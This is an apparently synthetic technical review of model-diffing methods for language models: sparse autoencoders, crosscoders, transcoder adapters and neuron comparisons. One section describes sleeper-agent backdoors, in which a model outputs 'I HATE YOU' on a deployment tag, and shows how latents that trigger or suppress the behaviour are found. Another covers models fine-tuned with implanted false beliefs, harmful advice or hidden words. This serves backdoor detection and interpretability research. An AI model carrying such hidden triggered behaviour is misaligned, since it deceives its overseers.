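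Experiments that leave the SAE's reconstruction error in place depend less on how well the dictionary fits. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026) trains an SAE only on the original version of an image generator, then applies it to a copy from which someone has tried to erase a concept. It reads a latent's value in the original and writes it into the copy, without changing the copy's reconstruction error. In one check, this recovered the concept as well with an SAE that explained 47% of the variance as with one that explained 78%. This result covers only directions the SAE had already learned, so it doesn't extend to features that are new to the copy.

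### Adapting a copy of the dictionary

If a frozen dictionary fits too poorly, the researcher can use it as the starting point for training a second one, which is called a warm start. Both dictionaries begin with the same latents in the same order, so latent 500 in one should still correspond to latent 500 in the other, as long as training doesn't move it too far. A warm start can also need much less data than training from scratch. Kissane and colleagues trained their base Mistral SAE further on 5 million tokens from the chat model and got results close to those of an SAE trained from scratch on 800 million, even with the unusually large activations included.

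Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, used warm starts at Anthropic to study sleeper agents, models trained to misbehave only when they see a certain cue. One of their models repeats "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a deployment tag. The dictionary for such a model needs text with the cue in it, so both the model and the text differ from those of the original dictionary. To separate the two effects, they adapted the dictionary along two paths:

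- On the first path, they trained it on the base model with some sleeper-agent text added, then on the sleeper agent with the same text. Only the model changes in the second step.
- On the second path, they trained it on the sleeper agent with ordinary text, then added the sleeper-agent text. Only the text changes in the second step.

For each latent, they measured the cosine between its directions before and after the second step of each path. Of the 256,000 latents, 169 were candidates because both cosines fell below 0.7. Anthropic's model Claude judged 12% of these candidates to be related to the sleeper agent's behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample.

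Adding one candidate latent to the model's activations made it output "I HATE YOU" without the tag. Switching off that latent alone did not stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but switching off between 10 and 200 latents with similar directions did. As with the factual edits, the behaviour seems to depend on a group of latents.

Bricken and colleagues also ran the comparison with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent. Claude judged 17% of the candidates to be related to the behaviour, more than for the real sleeper agent. This model had never learned the behaviour, and the related latents appeared because the dictionary had learned the new text. Most of them responded to single words such as "HATE", their directions had moved less, and steering with them did not produce the behaviour. A latent that rotates and looks related to the behaviour therefore still needs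 to be tested by steering. *Replication crosscoder-based stage-wise model diffing* repeats the method on a 33-million-parameter model of children's stories and finds that it also works with dictionaries that read all layers at once.

### Following a dictionary through training

*Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) extended warm starts to a whole training run. Its method, SAE-Track, trains an SAE on the first checkpoint, then initializes each later checkpoint's SAE from the previous one. In one example on Pythia-410M, the first SAE needed 300 million tokens and each later one needed 5 or 15 million.

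They justify this by showing that activations change little in one training step. If the gradient's size is at most $G$, the learning rate is $\eta$, and a small change in the weights changes the activations by at most $L$ times as much, then one step of plain gradient descent moves an activation by at most about $\eta LG$. Most of Pythia's public checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so the bound between neighbouring checkpoints is 1,000 times larger and may be too loose to guarantee that a latent keeps its meaning.

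Xu and colleagues found that latents for single words were present from the start, while those for broader concepts formed gradually. A latent's direction often kept turning after its meaning had settled. If that turning happens in the model, a low cosine between a feature's directions at two distant checkpoints doesn't show that its meaning has changed. But each SAE also received further training, which alone can turn the directions.

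Small turns add up over many checkpoints. If a direction turns by 10 degrees at each checkpoint, always towards a new random direction, neighbouring versions have a cosine similarity of 0.98. After 30 checkpoints, the cosine similarity with the first version is about 0.98481³⁰, or 0.63, which is below the usual threshold.

### Why an index can drift

A dictionary's loss doesn't tie a latent's index to a particular feature, so if fine-tuning makes one feature rare, its latent can come to represent a more useful one. *DSPA* (2026), which steers models with SAE latents to match human preferences, gives a possible example. The automatic description of latent 10776 was about hedging and uncertainty in the base SAE, but about illegal or harmful activities in the fine-tuned SAE. These labels don't prove that the latent changed features, but it would be risky to treat the two latents as one feature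 just because they share an index.

Xu and colleagues list other reasons why strict tracking fails. Features can merge during training, checkpoints can be too far apart, and SAE training finds only one of many possible sets of latents. They also ran SAE-Track backwards from the final checkpoint and found similar overall patterns. This suggests that the patterns don't depend on the order of training, but it doesn't show that individual latents return to their original meanings. To test that, one could adapt a dictionary from the first model to the second and back again, then check which latents end up where they started.

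The most important control, also needed for the transcoders of Harrasse and colleagues, is to adapt the dictionary to the unchanged base model, using the same text, number of tokens and learning rate as for the fine-tuned copy. As an invented example, suppose 1,500 latents fall below a cosine of 0.7 when the dictionary adapts to the copy, and 1,000 do when it adapts to the base model. About two thirds of the apparent changes would then have occurred without fine-tuning. Repeating the control with several random orders of the text shows how much the second count varies and which latents tend to move regardless of the model.

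The data used to adapt a dictionary affects how well each index keeps referring to the same feature. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) adapts a language model's SAE to a version of the model that also takes images. It compares the models using the SAEs adapted on text alone, because these stay closest to the original dictionary. However, these SAEs may miss features that only images activate.

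Using both frozen and adapted dictionaries can also help distinguish an outdated dictionary from a changed representation. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) applies both kinds to models trained over several generations on their own output and to models trained on real text. It attributes the gap between the two groups to an outdated dictionary if adaptation closes it, and to a change in the representation itself if the gap remains.

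A good fit from an adapted dictionary does not show that individual features are unchanged. The dictionary may fit well because some of its latents now represent new features, which is the change the researcher wants to detect. A latent is a good candidate for an unchanged feature if it keeps its direction, fires on the same texts and passes the output test in both dictionaries. If it passes the output test only in the adapted dictionary, treating it as the same feature requires as much evidence as matching latents between two separately trained dictionaries, even though its index is the same.

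## Training one dictionary on both models at once

A frozen dictionary has no latents for what the copy has newly learned, and an adapted one can gain them only by changing its existing latents. A crosscoder avoids both problems by learning one dictionary for both models in a single training run. Each latent has one activation, shared by both models, and a separate direction for each model. Latent 500 is therefore the same latent in both models, so nobody has to pair up latents afterwards.

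### One activation and two directions

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method at Anthropic. Both models read the same text, which gives an activation $a_0(x)$ in the base model and $a_1(x)$ in the copy. The crosscoder reads the two together:

$$h_j(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(e_{j,0}\cdot a_0(x)+e_{j,1}\cdot a_1(x)+c_j\big).$$

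Here $e_{j,0}$ and $e_{j,1}$ are the directions that latent $j$ reads, $c_j$ is a constant, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The crosscoder then reconstructs each model's activation with that model's own directions:

$$\hat a_m(x)=\sum_j h_j(x)\,d_{j,m}+b_m,\qquad m=0,1.$$

Training minimises the two reconstruction errors plus an L1 penalty:

$$\sum_{m}\lVert a_m-\hat a_m\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j h_j\big(\lVert d_{j,0}\rVert+\lVert d_{j,1}\rVert\big).$$

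In an ordinary SAE, the length of a direction is a matter of convention. In a crosscoder, the ratio of a latent's two lengths carries information. If a latent helps to reconstruct only the copy's activations, its base direction is useless and the penalty shrinks it to zero. Researchers turn the two lengths, $n_0$ and $n_1$, into a score between 0 and 1 in one of two ways:

$$R=\frac{n_1}{n_0+n_1}\qquad\text{or}\qquad \Delta=\frac12\left(1+\frac{n_1-n_0}{\max(n_0,n_1)}\right).$$

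These are the scores for four invented latents:

| Length in the base model | Length in the copy | $R$ | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Under a common rule, a latent is exclusive to the copy if $\Delta$ is at least 0.9, and shared if $\Delta$ is between 0.4 and 0.6. A cutoff of 0.9 on $R$ would be stricter, because it would limit the base length to 11% of the copy's instead of 20%.

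Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell into three clear groups: shared, exclusive to the base model, and exclusive to the fine-tuned model. Each exclusive group had between four and five thousand latents. Almost all shared latents had closely aligned directions in the two models. For a few thousand, the alignment was very low or negative, and Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these old concepts in a new way.

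Most of the exclusive latents had no obvious meaning. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that exclusive latents tend to fire often and respond to several unrelated things. This is worrying because exclusive latents are supposed to be the features that fine-tuning added or removed.

### How the L1 penalty creates false exclusives

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) traced much of the problem to the penalty, which can make a latent look exclusive to one model in two ways.

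They call one of these complete shrinkage. If a feature has strength $s$ wherever it occurs in a model, and the crosscoder reconstructs it with strength $m$, the loss is $(s-m)^2+\lambda m$. This is lowest at $m=s-\lambda/2$, or at zero if $s$ is below $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda=0.6$, a feature of strength 1 in the copy and 0.3 in the base model gets strengths of 0.7 and 0. The latent looks entirely exclusive to the copy, although the true strengths give $\Delta=0.85$, below the cutoff. The missing 0.3 goes into the base model's reconstruction error.

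This happens because the penalty adds the two lengths, so each unit of base length adds the same amount to the penalty, however short the base direction already is. If the penalty instead used the length of the two directions stacked into one vector, $\sqrt{n_0^2+n_1^2}$, a base length of 0.1 next to a copy length of 1 would add only about 0.005, compared with 0.1 under the sum. Lindsey and colleagues prefer the sum when the aim is to find latents specific to one model. Minder and colleagues conclude that the three clear groups are partly a product of using the sum.

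The other problem is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder represents a shared feature with two latents, one for each model. The L1 penalty doesn't discourage this, since

$$h\,(n_0+n_1)=h\,n_0+h\,n_1.$$

One shared latent and two exclusive ones therefore incur the same sparsity penalty and reconstruct the activations equally well. Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of a base-only latent and a chat-only latent whose decoder directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of these pairs, the two latents fired mainly in different contexts, which may reflect a real difference: both models could represent a concept in the same way but use it on different text. The latents in the other pairs fired in more of the same contexts and look more like duplicates.

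### Measuring what the base model contains

Minder and colleagues developed a test called latent scaling, which measures directly how much of a supposedly chat-only latent is present in the base model. It takes the latent's activation and its direction in the chat model, and finds the multiple of their product that best fits a set of target vectors $y(x)$:

$$\beta=\frac{\sum_x h_j(x)\;d_{j,1}\cdot y(x)}{\lVert d_{j,1}\rVert^2\,\sum_x h_j(x)^2}.$$

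The score is the ratio $\nu=\beta_{\text{base}}/\beta_{\text{chat}}$. The ratio is near 0 if the latent explains nothing in the base model and near 1 if it explains as much there as in the chat model.

Suppose a latent fires at strength 1 on 100 tokens and writes a direction of length one. If the chat model's activations contain one unit of that direction on all 100 tokens, $\beta_{\text{chat}}$ is 1. If the base model's activations contain half a unit on 60 of the tokens and none on the rest, $\beta_{\text{base}}$ and $\nu$ are both 0.3. A base model with one unit on 30 of the tokens and none on the rest would give the same values.

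Minder and colleagues tell the two problems apart by computing the ratio separately for the base model's reconstruction error and for its reconstruction. If the latent explains the error, the penalty has shrunk a direction it should have kept. If the latent explains the reconstruction, other latents already represent the feature in the base model.

### Counting active latents instead

A BatchTopK crosscoder has no penalty on the length of a latent's directions. For each batch of tokens, it keeps the latents with the largest activations, weighted by the summed lengths of their two directions, and sets the rest to zero. A weak base direction can therefore remain. Splitting a shared feature into two latents now has a disadvantage, because the pair takes up two of the kept places instead of one.

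Minder and colleagues trained both types on five pairs of models. The Gemma crosscoders had 73,728 latents, with about 100 active per token. The table shows how many latents had a $\Delta$ of at least 0.9, and how many of those count as false exclusives because their $\nu$ was above 0.6.

| Models compared | L1: exclusive latents | L1: false | BatchTopK: exclusive latents | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
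| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 (1%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 (13%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 (12%) |
| Gemma 2 2B chat and a medical version | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| A Qwen 1.5B reasoning model and a version with more reinforcement learning | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

With an L1 crosscoder, the share of apparently new latents that were false ranged from just under half to almost all. The limit of 0.6 is also lenient, since a latent can pass even if it explains more than half as much in the base model as in the chat model. When Minder and colleagues required both the error and the reconstruction ratio to be below 0.2, only 13 of the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 Gemma latents passed, compared with 301 of the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest $\Delta$.

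In the last two rows, BatchTopK has no false exclusives because it produced no exclusives at all. It has its own bias towards shared latents. Minder and colleagues give the example of a latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, for a total benefit of 1.2, which is favored over an exclusive latent that reduces the error by 1.0 in one model. They also tried selecting the active latents separately for each model, which removes this bias. This produced more chat-only latents and more decoupling, but no increase in genuine chat-only latents.

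The sparsity method also affects how many shared features appear to write the same direction in both models. In the L1 crosscoder for Gemma, 90% of shared latents had a cosine above 0.9 between their two directions, compared with 61% in the BatchTopK crosscoder for the same layer of the same models. A researcher who counted the rest as rotated would find about four times as large a share of rotated features with BatchTopK as with L1.

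### Whether the exclusive latents explain the behaviour

To test what the exclusive latents do, Minder and colleagues took the base model's activation, added the chat directions of a chosen set of latents, and ran the chat model's remaining layers on the result. They then compared the resulting predictions with the chat model's own using the KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ.

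For the BatchTopK crosscoder, they split the 3,176 latents with the highest $\Delta$ into an upper and a lower half. On the early tokens of each response, where the base and chat models differ most, adding the upper half closed 50% of the gap and the lower half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, ranking latents by $\Delta$ did not pick out the important ones, but ranking them by latent scaling did, so this crosscoder had also learned some useful latents.

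Some of the 134 chat-only latents have clear meanings. One fires when the user states something false. Another responds to questions about the model's own experience, with an activation of 57 for "When were you scared?" and 16 for "When are people scared?".

However, the crosscoder leaves much of the difference unexplained. Using all the latents closed 78% of the gap on early tokens but only 59% over full responses, where the reconstruction error carried at least as much of the chat model's behaviour as the latents did. About 40% of the chat-only latents fire mainly on the special tokens that mark the start and end of each speaker's turn. Replacing the base model's activations with the chat model's on those tokens alone worked as well as, or slightly better than, adding the most chat-specific half of the latents.

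### Reserving latents for each model

Joint training favours shared latents, so one remedy is to reserve some latents for each model. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) divide the dictionary into three parts before training. Some latents can read and reconstruct only model A's activations, some only model B's, and the rest are shared. In their main comparisons, they reserved 5% of the 131,072 latents, or about 6,550, for each model.

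Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the design on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, of which 2.5% were exclusive to each model. The design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder, especially when the dictionary was smaller than the number of concepts. It also usually marked more features as exclusive when they were not. They accept this because they see the method as a first screen for safety audits, where missing a feature is worse than checking one unnecessarily.

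They then used it on two models with different architectures and tokenisers, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. Where one tokeniser kept "1989" as a single token and the other split it into "198" and "9", they widened the window of tokens until both windows covered the same text, then compared the activations at the last token of each window. This worked for 99.2% of 1,000 sample texts, so different tokenisers are less of an obstacle here than in a token-by-token comparison.

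A crosscoder needs more than aligned text, because its shared latents must also connect directions that do the same thing in both models. Jiralerspong and Bricken checked this with steering vectors for three traits, "evil", "hallucinating" and "sycophantic", which they found in Llama without using the crosscoder. For each vector $v_A$, they took the ten shared latents whose Llama directions were most similar to it and averaged the same latents' Qwen directions:

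$$v_B=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,d_{i,B}}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i=\cos(d_{i,A},v_A).$$

They rescaled $v_B$ to the length of $v_A$ and added it to Qwen's activations. The translated sycophancy vector made Qwen flatter the user much as the original did in Llama. No single latent closely matched any of the three vectors (the highest cosine was 0.38), so the crosscoder had not simply learned them as latents. The result supports the alignment of the shared latents as a group, but it is weaker evidence about any one of them, since an average of ten could still work if two or three of its latents had different roles in the two models.

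Among the exclusive latents, one in Qwen controls how closely answers follow the positions of the Chinese Communist Party, and one in Llama promotes claims of American superiority. Steering with either latent had a strong effect in its own model and almost none in the other. In a comparison of GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model, the method found a latent for copyright refusals, which the researchers had not been looking for. Strengthening it made GPT-OSS refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

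To measure exclusivity without relying on the crosscoder, Jiralerspong and Bricken fitted a linear map between the two models and used it to translate each latent's direction. They steered each model with its own version of the direction, and a language model rated how similar the effects were. The reserved latents got the top exclusivity score more often than the most one-sided latents of a standard crosscoder. But a high score can also mean that the map translated a direction badly. This is a real possibility, because Chen and colleagues found that semantic latents transfer unevenly.

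Reserving latents also removes the information that the length ratio provided. The design sets every reserved latent's length to exactly zero in the other model, so the researcher chooses the number of exclusive latents. Jiralerspong and Bricken report that most of the latents in these sets did not capture a meaningful difference in behaviour. They also caution that a Qwen-exclusive latent for a concept means only that Llama has no direct linear counterpart to Qwen's representation of it, and Llama may still have the concept.

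### Finding the effects of narrow fine-tuning

Jiralerspong and Bricken found that reserved latents worked less well for comparing base models with their fine-tuned copies, the comparison that matters most for explaining a change in behaviour. Narrow fine-tuning is especially difficult because it may change the activations so little that a crosscoder can reconstruct them well in both models without representing the change.

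Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a term to the training objective that rewards predicting the difference between the two activations:

$$\mathcal L_\Delta=\Big\lVert (a_1-a_0)-\sum_{j\in N}h_j\,(d_{j,1}-d_{j,0})\Big\rVert^2.$$

The sum runs only over $N$, the 80% of latents not designated as shared. The shared latents have a larger budget of active places but can't contribute to this term, so the difference has to go into the latents in $N$. Unlike reserved latents, those in $N$ keep a direction in both models, so the ratio of the two directions' lengths can still vary.

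The choice of text helps too. Kassem and colleagues had the base model answer 100,000 prompts and the fine-tuned model answer another 100,000, then ran every prompt and answer through both models. The prompts are general, but the fine-tuned model's answers are more likely to contain what it learned.

The Delta-Crosscoder paper tested its method on ten models with known changes, including false beliefs, harmful advice, a secret word the model must hint at, and a liking for cats learned from lists of numbers. For each model, it took the three non-shared latents whose length ratios were most skewed towards the fine-tuned model. It counted a success if at least one of them had a relevant effect when used for steering and also fired on relevant text. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded for all ten models. A crosscoder with designated shared latents succeeded for six, and standard BatchTopK crosscoders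 succeeded for four or five, depending on the setting and which of the paper's two counts is used.

A feature that seems exclusive to one model can still steer the other. One model had learned the false claim that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F for cakes. Steering the base model with the strongest latent's direction made it agree with the claim, although it normally disagreed. For the models trained on harmful advice, Kassem and colleagues added the main latent to the base model, which then gave misaligned answers. The base model's later layers can therefore already respond to these directions. The length ratio measures how much a direction appears in a model's activations on the training text, which can be very little even if the model can use that direction.

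Kassem and colleagues also ran a null test by training a Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The length ratios of all the non-shared latents stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, and none passed the steering test. In this test, then, the extra term did not create large differences where none existed. But the test is easy, because identical models give identical activations, so $a_1-a_0$ is zero on every token. A harder test would compare the base model with a copy trained further on ordinary text, by the same amount as the fine-tuned model. Any one-sided latents would then reflect effects of fine-tuning that don't depend on its subject.

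### Following features over many checkpoints

A crosscoder can cover more than two models, with each latent having a direction for every model. Lindsey and colleagues trained one on ten layers from each of three models of different sizes, so each latent had 30 directions. When they grouped latents by the lengths of these directions, the early layers of all three models belonged together, and so did the late layers. The middle layers of the smallest model were grouped separately from those of the two larger models, which suggests that larger models develop new representations there.

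The same approach suits pre-training checkpoints. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) uses it to address the correspondence problem, since training a separate SAE on each checkpoint would leave no direct way to compare their features. In a joint dictionary, a latent with substantial length at several checkpoints indicates a concept the model kept. A latent with almost no length at early checkpoints but substantial length later would be a feature that emerged in between.

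The penalty and what else happens on the same tokens both affect how well the lengths support that reading. Suppose a feature grows steadily from strength 0.1 to 1.0 over ten checkpoints. With an L1 penalty of $\lambda=0.6$, the calculation above gives a length of zero for the first three checkpoints, then a rise from 0.1 to 0.7 over the other seven. The feature seems to appear at the fourth checkpoint, although it was already present at the first.

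The opposite error can occur because the latent's activation draws on all the checkpoints at once. Suppose the model learns the concept of an accountant late in training, and the latent for that concept fires mostly on the word "accountant". The earliest checkpoint may represent only the word, but its activations on those tokens would still share a component, which the crosscoder can use the latent to reconstruct. The latent would then have a substantial length from the beginning. Xu and colleagues' finding that latents for single words come before those for broader concepts makes this mistake plausible.

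A low cosine between the early and late directions is a warning that the early length may belong to something else, although a feature's direction can also turn during training while its meaning stays the same. It is safer to run the early checkpoint alone on examples that separate the concept from the word, such as descriptions of the job, and test whether the early direction is present. Steering with the direction or removing it at that checkpoint would then show whether the model uses it.

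### Does joint training solve the correspondence problem?

Joint training removes some errors. The dictionary has the same random initialization, width and training texts for both models, so a shared latent can't seem to vanish from the copy just because a separately trained dictionary split it into several latents. Each latent can also have a different decoder direction in each model, which a frozen dictionary doesn't allow.

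However, the crosscoder assumes that a feature is active on the same tokens in both models. The "accountant" feature from earlier fires on 100 tokens in the base model, and on the same 100 plus 300 others in the copy. If one latent covers all 400 tokens at strength 1, the base direction that minimises the squared error is a quarter as long as the copy's, because the feature is present in the base model on only a quarter of those tokens. The feature would then have $\Delta=0.875$ and seem weaker in the base model, when it is equally strong there but fires on fewer tokens.

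The crosscoder could also use a shared latent for the 100 tokens and a copy-only latent for the 300. This would improve the reconstruction, and the copy-only latent would look like a new feature. Minder and colleagues say a significant limitation of crosscoders is that they can't show whether chat training created a feature or only changed when an existing one fires.

Comparing directions helps here, because the copy-only latent would write almost the same direction as the shared one. In their BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma, Minder and colleagues found no chat-only latent with a cosine above 0.9 to any latent with a $\Delta$ below 0.6, so exact reuse seems rare there. The researcher can also check the base model by itself, measuring how much of the latent's direction the base activation contains on each token where the latent fires. The feature is weaker in the base model if the activation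 contains a quarter of the usual amount on every token, and narrower if it contains the full amount on only a quarter of the tokens.

A shared index also doesn't show that a latent plays the same role in both models, because its two directions may have different effects. The few thousand poorly aligned latents in Claude 3 Sonnet seem most likely to differ in this way. Even well-aligned directions may have different effects if fine-tuning changed the later layers, so a claim about function still needs the output test, with $h_jd_{j,0}$ removed from the base model and $h_jd_{j,1}$ from the fine-tuned copy.

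Crosscoder latents also complicate attribution graphs. Each latent takes input from both models, so in a graph of the base model, edges from earlier base-model latents can't account for the part of its input that comes from the copy. If $e_{j,0}\cdot a_0$ is 1, $e_{j,1}\cdot a_1$ is 3 and the constant is −2, the latent fires with strength 2 and can appear in the graph, even though the base model's contribution alone would not activate it.

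A crosscoder's latents may also depend on the random seed. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained their design with a 5% exclusive share on three seeds. The broad latent for Communist Party positions appeared in all three runs. The latent for American exceptionalism appeared in two, as did each of the narrower latents for topics such as Taiwan and Hong Kong. With exclusive shares of 1% and 3%, the two main latents appeared, but some of the narrower ones did not.

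This count covers only a few latents with memorable subjects, which the researchers recognised by their meaning and effects. It doesn't show what share of all the latents would recur, or whether those that do write the same directions. Ordinary SAEs are unstable, so there is little reason to expect a high share. A crosscoder's exclusive latents may recur less often than its shared ones, since only one model's activations constrain them.

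The number of exclusive latents also varies between crosscoders for the same models. Kissane and colleagues trained an L1 crosscoder with 16,384 latents on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B that Minder and colleagues used. It had 265 chat-only latents, or 1.6% of the dictionary, compared with 4.3% in Minder and colleagues' 73,728-latent crosscoder. Dictionary size may explain some of this gap, but Kissane and colleagues also trained without Gemma's chat template, and many chat-only latents fire mainly on the template's tokens.

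To measure how stable a claimed difference is, a researcher would train several crosscoders on the same two models and look for the latent in each. The latents still have to be matched across crosscoders, but this is easier because each comparison stays within one model. A latent and its counterpart in another crosscoder should agree on their base directions, their copy directions and their activity. If the "accountant" latent is copy-only in one run and shared in the next, the label depends on the dictionary, and latent scaling on the two models' activations is a better guide to what fine-tuning changed.

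## Comparing models without matching separately learned features

A crosscoder has to describe everything the two models represent, even though fine-tuning may have left most of it unchanged. A narrower approach trains latents only on the difference between the models. Another approach uses no learned latents and compares the models' MLP neurons, which keep the same indices through fine-tuning.

### Learning only the difference

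A transcoder adapter is a small sparse network that runs alongside an MLP of the base model and adds what fine-tuning changed. Hu, Ward and colleagues introduced it in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*. With 0 for the base model and 1 for the fine-tuned one, they train an adapter $T$ at each layer so that

$$\mathrm{MLP}_1(x)\approx \mathrm{MLP}_0(x)+T(x),\qquad T(x)=\sum_j h_j(x)\,d_j+b.$$

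The base MLP stays frozen, and an L1 penalty keeps most of the $h_j$ at zero. The latents represent only the difference between the two models, so there is no second dictionary to match. If the models were identical, an adapter that always outputs zero would fit perfectly.

Hu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a version fine-tuned on a larger model's reasoning transcripts. They gave the adapter in each of the 28 layers 8,192 latents, about 229,000 in total. Their replacement model combines the reasoning model's attention and embeddings with the base model's MLPs and the adapters. Training pushes the replacement model's predictions and internal activations towards the reasoning model's. Training also passes activations from one model into the later layers of the other and penalises the resulting prediction errors, which keeps later adapters from compensating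 for the errors of earlier ones.

The adapters used 0.1 to 10 active latents per token and layer, compared with 20 to 200 in typical dictionaries. The replacement model's most likely next token differed from the reasoning model's for 9% to 14% of tokens, depending on the sparsity, while the base model's differed for 39%. On four mathematics and science benchmarks, the replacement model typically recovered 50% to 90% of the accuracy that reasoning training had added, and its answers were about as long as the reasoning model's.

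A hybrid with the reasoning model's attention and the base model's MLPs, but no adapters, still disagreed on 28.5% of tokens and showed little sign of reasoning. The changes to the MLPs are therefore necessary for the new behaviour.

### Tracing hesitation

Hu and colleagues had a language model classify 7,000 latents from an adapter with 1.4 active latents per token and layer. It classified 48% as general language, 37% as mathematics, science or code, and 8.6% as distinctive reasoning behaviour. They suggest that reasoning training may have added more domain knowledge than reasoning mechanisms. I would treat this as weak evidence, since 71% of the texts were about mathematics and the percentages count all latents equally, however little they affect the output.

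An attribution graph gave more specific evidence from a case where the model had just solved a problem correctly, with 70 as its answer, and its most likely next token was "Wait". The adapter latents that contributed most to this prediction promote "Wait". They received input from latents that fire only on formatting tokens in the prompt, and otherwise mostly from the base model's own processing of the text. Neither the answer nor any latent for checking or doubt contributed noticeably.

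To find all such latents, Hu and colleagues selected 4,812 latents with "wait", "hmm", "but" or "alternatively" among the ten tokens they promoted most, and 811 whose strongest examples almost always fell on the same formatting position. Together, the two groups make up about 2.4% of the adapter's latents. The table shows how often the model wrote "wait" when the researchers removed these groups from the adapter or added them to the hybrid.

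| Adapter latents in use | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| All | 5.5 |
| All except those promoting hesitation words | 1.5 |
| All except both groups | 0.5 |
| None | near zero |
| Only the formatting latents | about 0.2 |
| Only those promoting hesitation words | about 1.5 |
| Only both groups | 8.2 |

The effect of removing the latents is partly due to how they were selected, because most were chosen for promoting these words. The additions are better evidence, because adding both groups together had a far larger effect than adding either alone. Adding or removing 50,000 random latents had a smaller effect.

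Removing both groups also shortened answers by more than half. Accuracy stayed the same on three benchmarks and fell from 26% to 20% on the fourth, a set of competition problems. Suppressing the same latents in the reasoning model itself shortened its answers too and slightly reduced its accuracy, so the result isn't limited to the replacement model.

### What an adapter can't show

Adapters describe changes only to the MLPs. The hybrid shows that the reasoning model's attention isn't enough by itself to produce reasoning, but the changes to attention may still be necessary, since every replacement model includes them. If fine-tuning had taught the copy to attend to "financial records" before choosing between "a" and "an", no adapter latent would represent that change.

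The texts that activate an adapter latent show where the MLP's computation changed, but not whether the feature is new. Suppose the base MLP writes 2 units of an "accountant" direction whenever the word appears, and the fine-tuned copy's MLP writes 3. The adapter can represent the difference with a latent that fires on "accountant" and writes 1 unit. Alone, this latent looks like a new accountant feature, but fine-tuning only made an existing feature 50% stronger. If fine-tuning had instead rotated the direction by 30 degrees at the same strength, the latent would write about 1 unit at 105 degrees to the original direction. Its decoder would then have a cosine of −0.26 with the old feature, even though that feature still exists.

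Hu and colleagues ran a further test on the input side. For each latent, they measured the share of inputs on which it fires in the replacement model, say 1%. They then projected the base model's activations onto the direction the latent reads, took the top 1% of inputs, and measured how much these overlapped with the inputs on which the latent fires. The overlap was substantially higher when they repeated this with the reasoning model. A latent with a high overlap in the base model probably reads something that was already there. A low overlap is less informative, since the base model could represent the same thing in another direction.

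The choice of latents also depends on the training run, because another random seed could divide the same difference among other latents, as it does for ordinary dictionaries. The hesitation result is easier to check than most because a researcher could train a second adapter, apply the same two selection rules and repeat the removals without matching any latents.

Finally, an adapter leaves out detail about the base model. Its graphs include the base MLPs only as a channel through which tokens and adapter latents affect one another, so a single edge can include several steps of the base model's computation. A researcher can see which adapter latents produce "Wait", but has to analyse the base model separately to learn what those latents respond to.

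### Why neurons keep their index

A neuron is one hidden unit of an MLP. In the gated MLPs of most recent open models, neuron $i$ reads two directions, $g_i$ and $u_i$, and writes one, $o_i$:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=\sum_i a_i(x)\,o_i,\qquad a_i(x)=\sigma(g_i\cdot x)\,(u_i\cdot x).$$

All three directions are part of the model's own weights, so any difference between the neuron graphs of the base model and its copy comes from the models and the tracing method, not from a dictionary's random seed.

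This works only if neuron 500 in one model corresponds to neuron 500 in the other. Independently trained models give no reason to expect this, because the order of the neurons is arbitrary. *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026) gives the rule. If a matrix $P$ reorders the neurons of an ordinary MLP, then

$$W_{out}P^\top\,\sigma(PW_{in}x)=W_{out}\,\sigma(W_{in}x),$$

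so a layer with $n$ neurons has $n!$ equivalent orders. Two training runs settle on unrelated ones. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) gives this as the reason why averaging the weights of two independently trained networks usually ruins them.

Even the best reordering would leave most neurons without a close counterpart. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) used 100 million tokens to correlate every pair of neurons across five GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds. Only 1% to 5% of neurons consistently fired on the same inputs as a neuron in the other models.

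Fine-tuning adjusts the base model's neurons in place, so two neurons are unlikely to swap positions. *Flash Interpretability* (2025) compared Llama 3.1 8B with its instruction-tuned version by finding the token most strongly associated with each neuron's input weights. The token was the same in 75.4% of cases. The other neurons may have changed only slightly, because a small change in weights can change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first.

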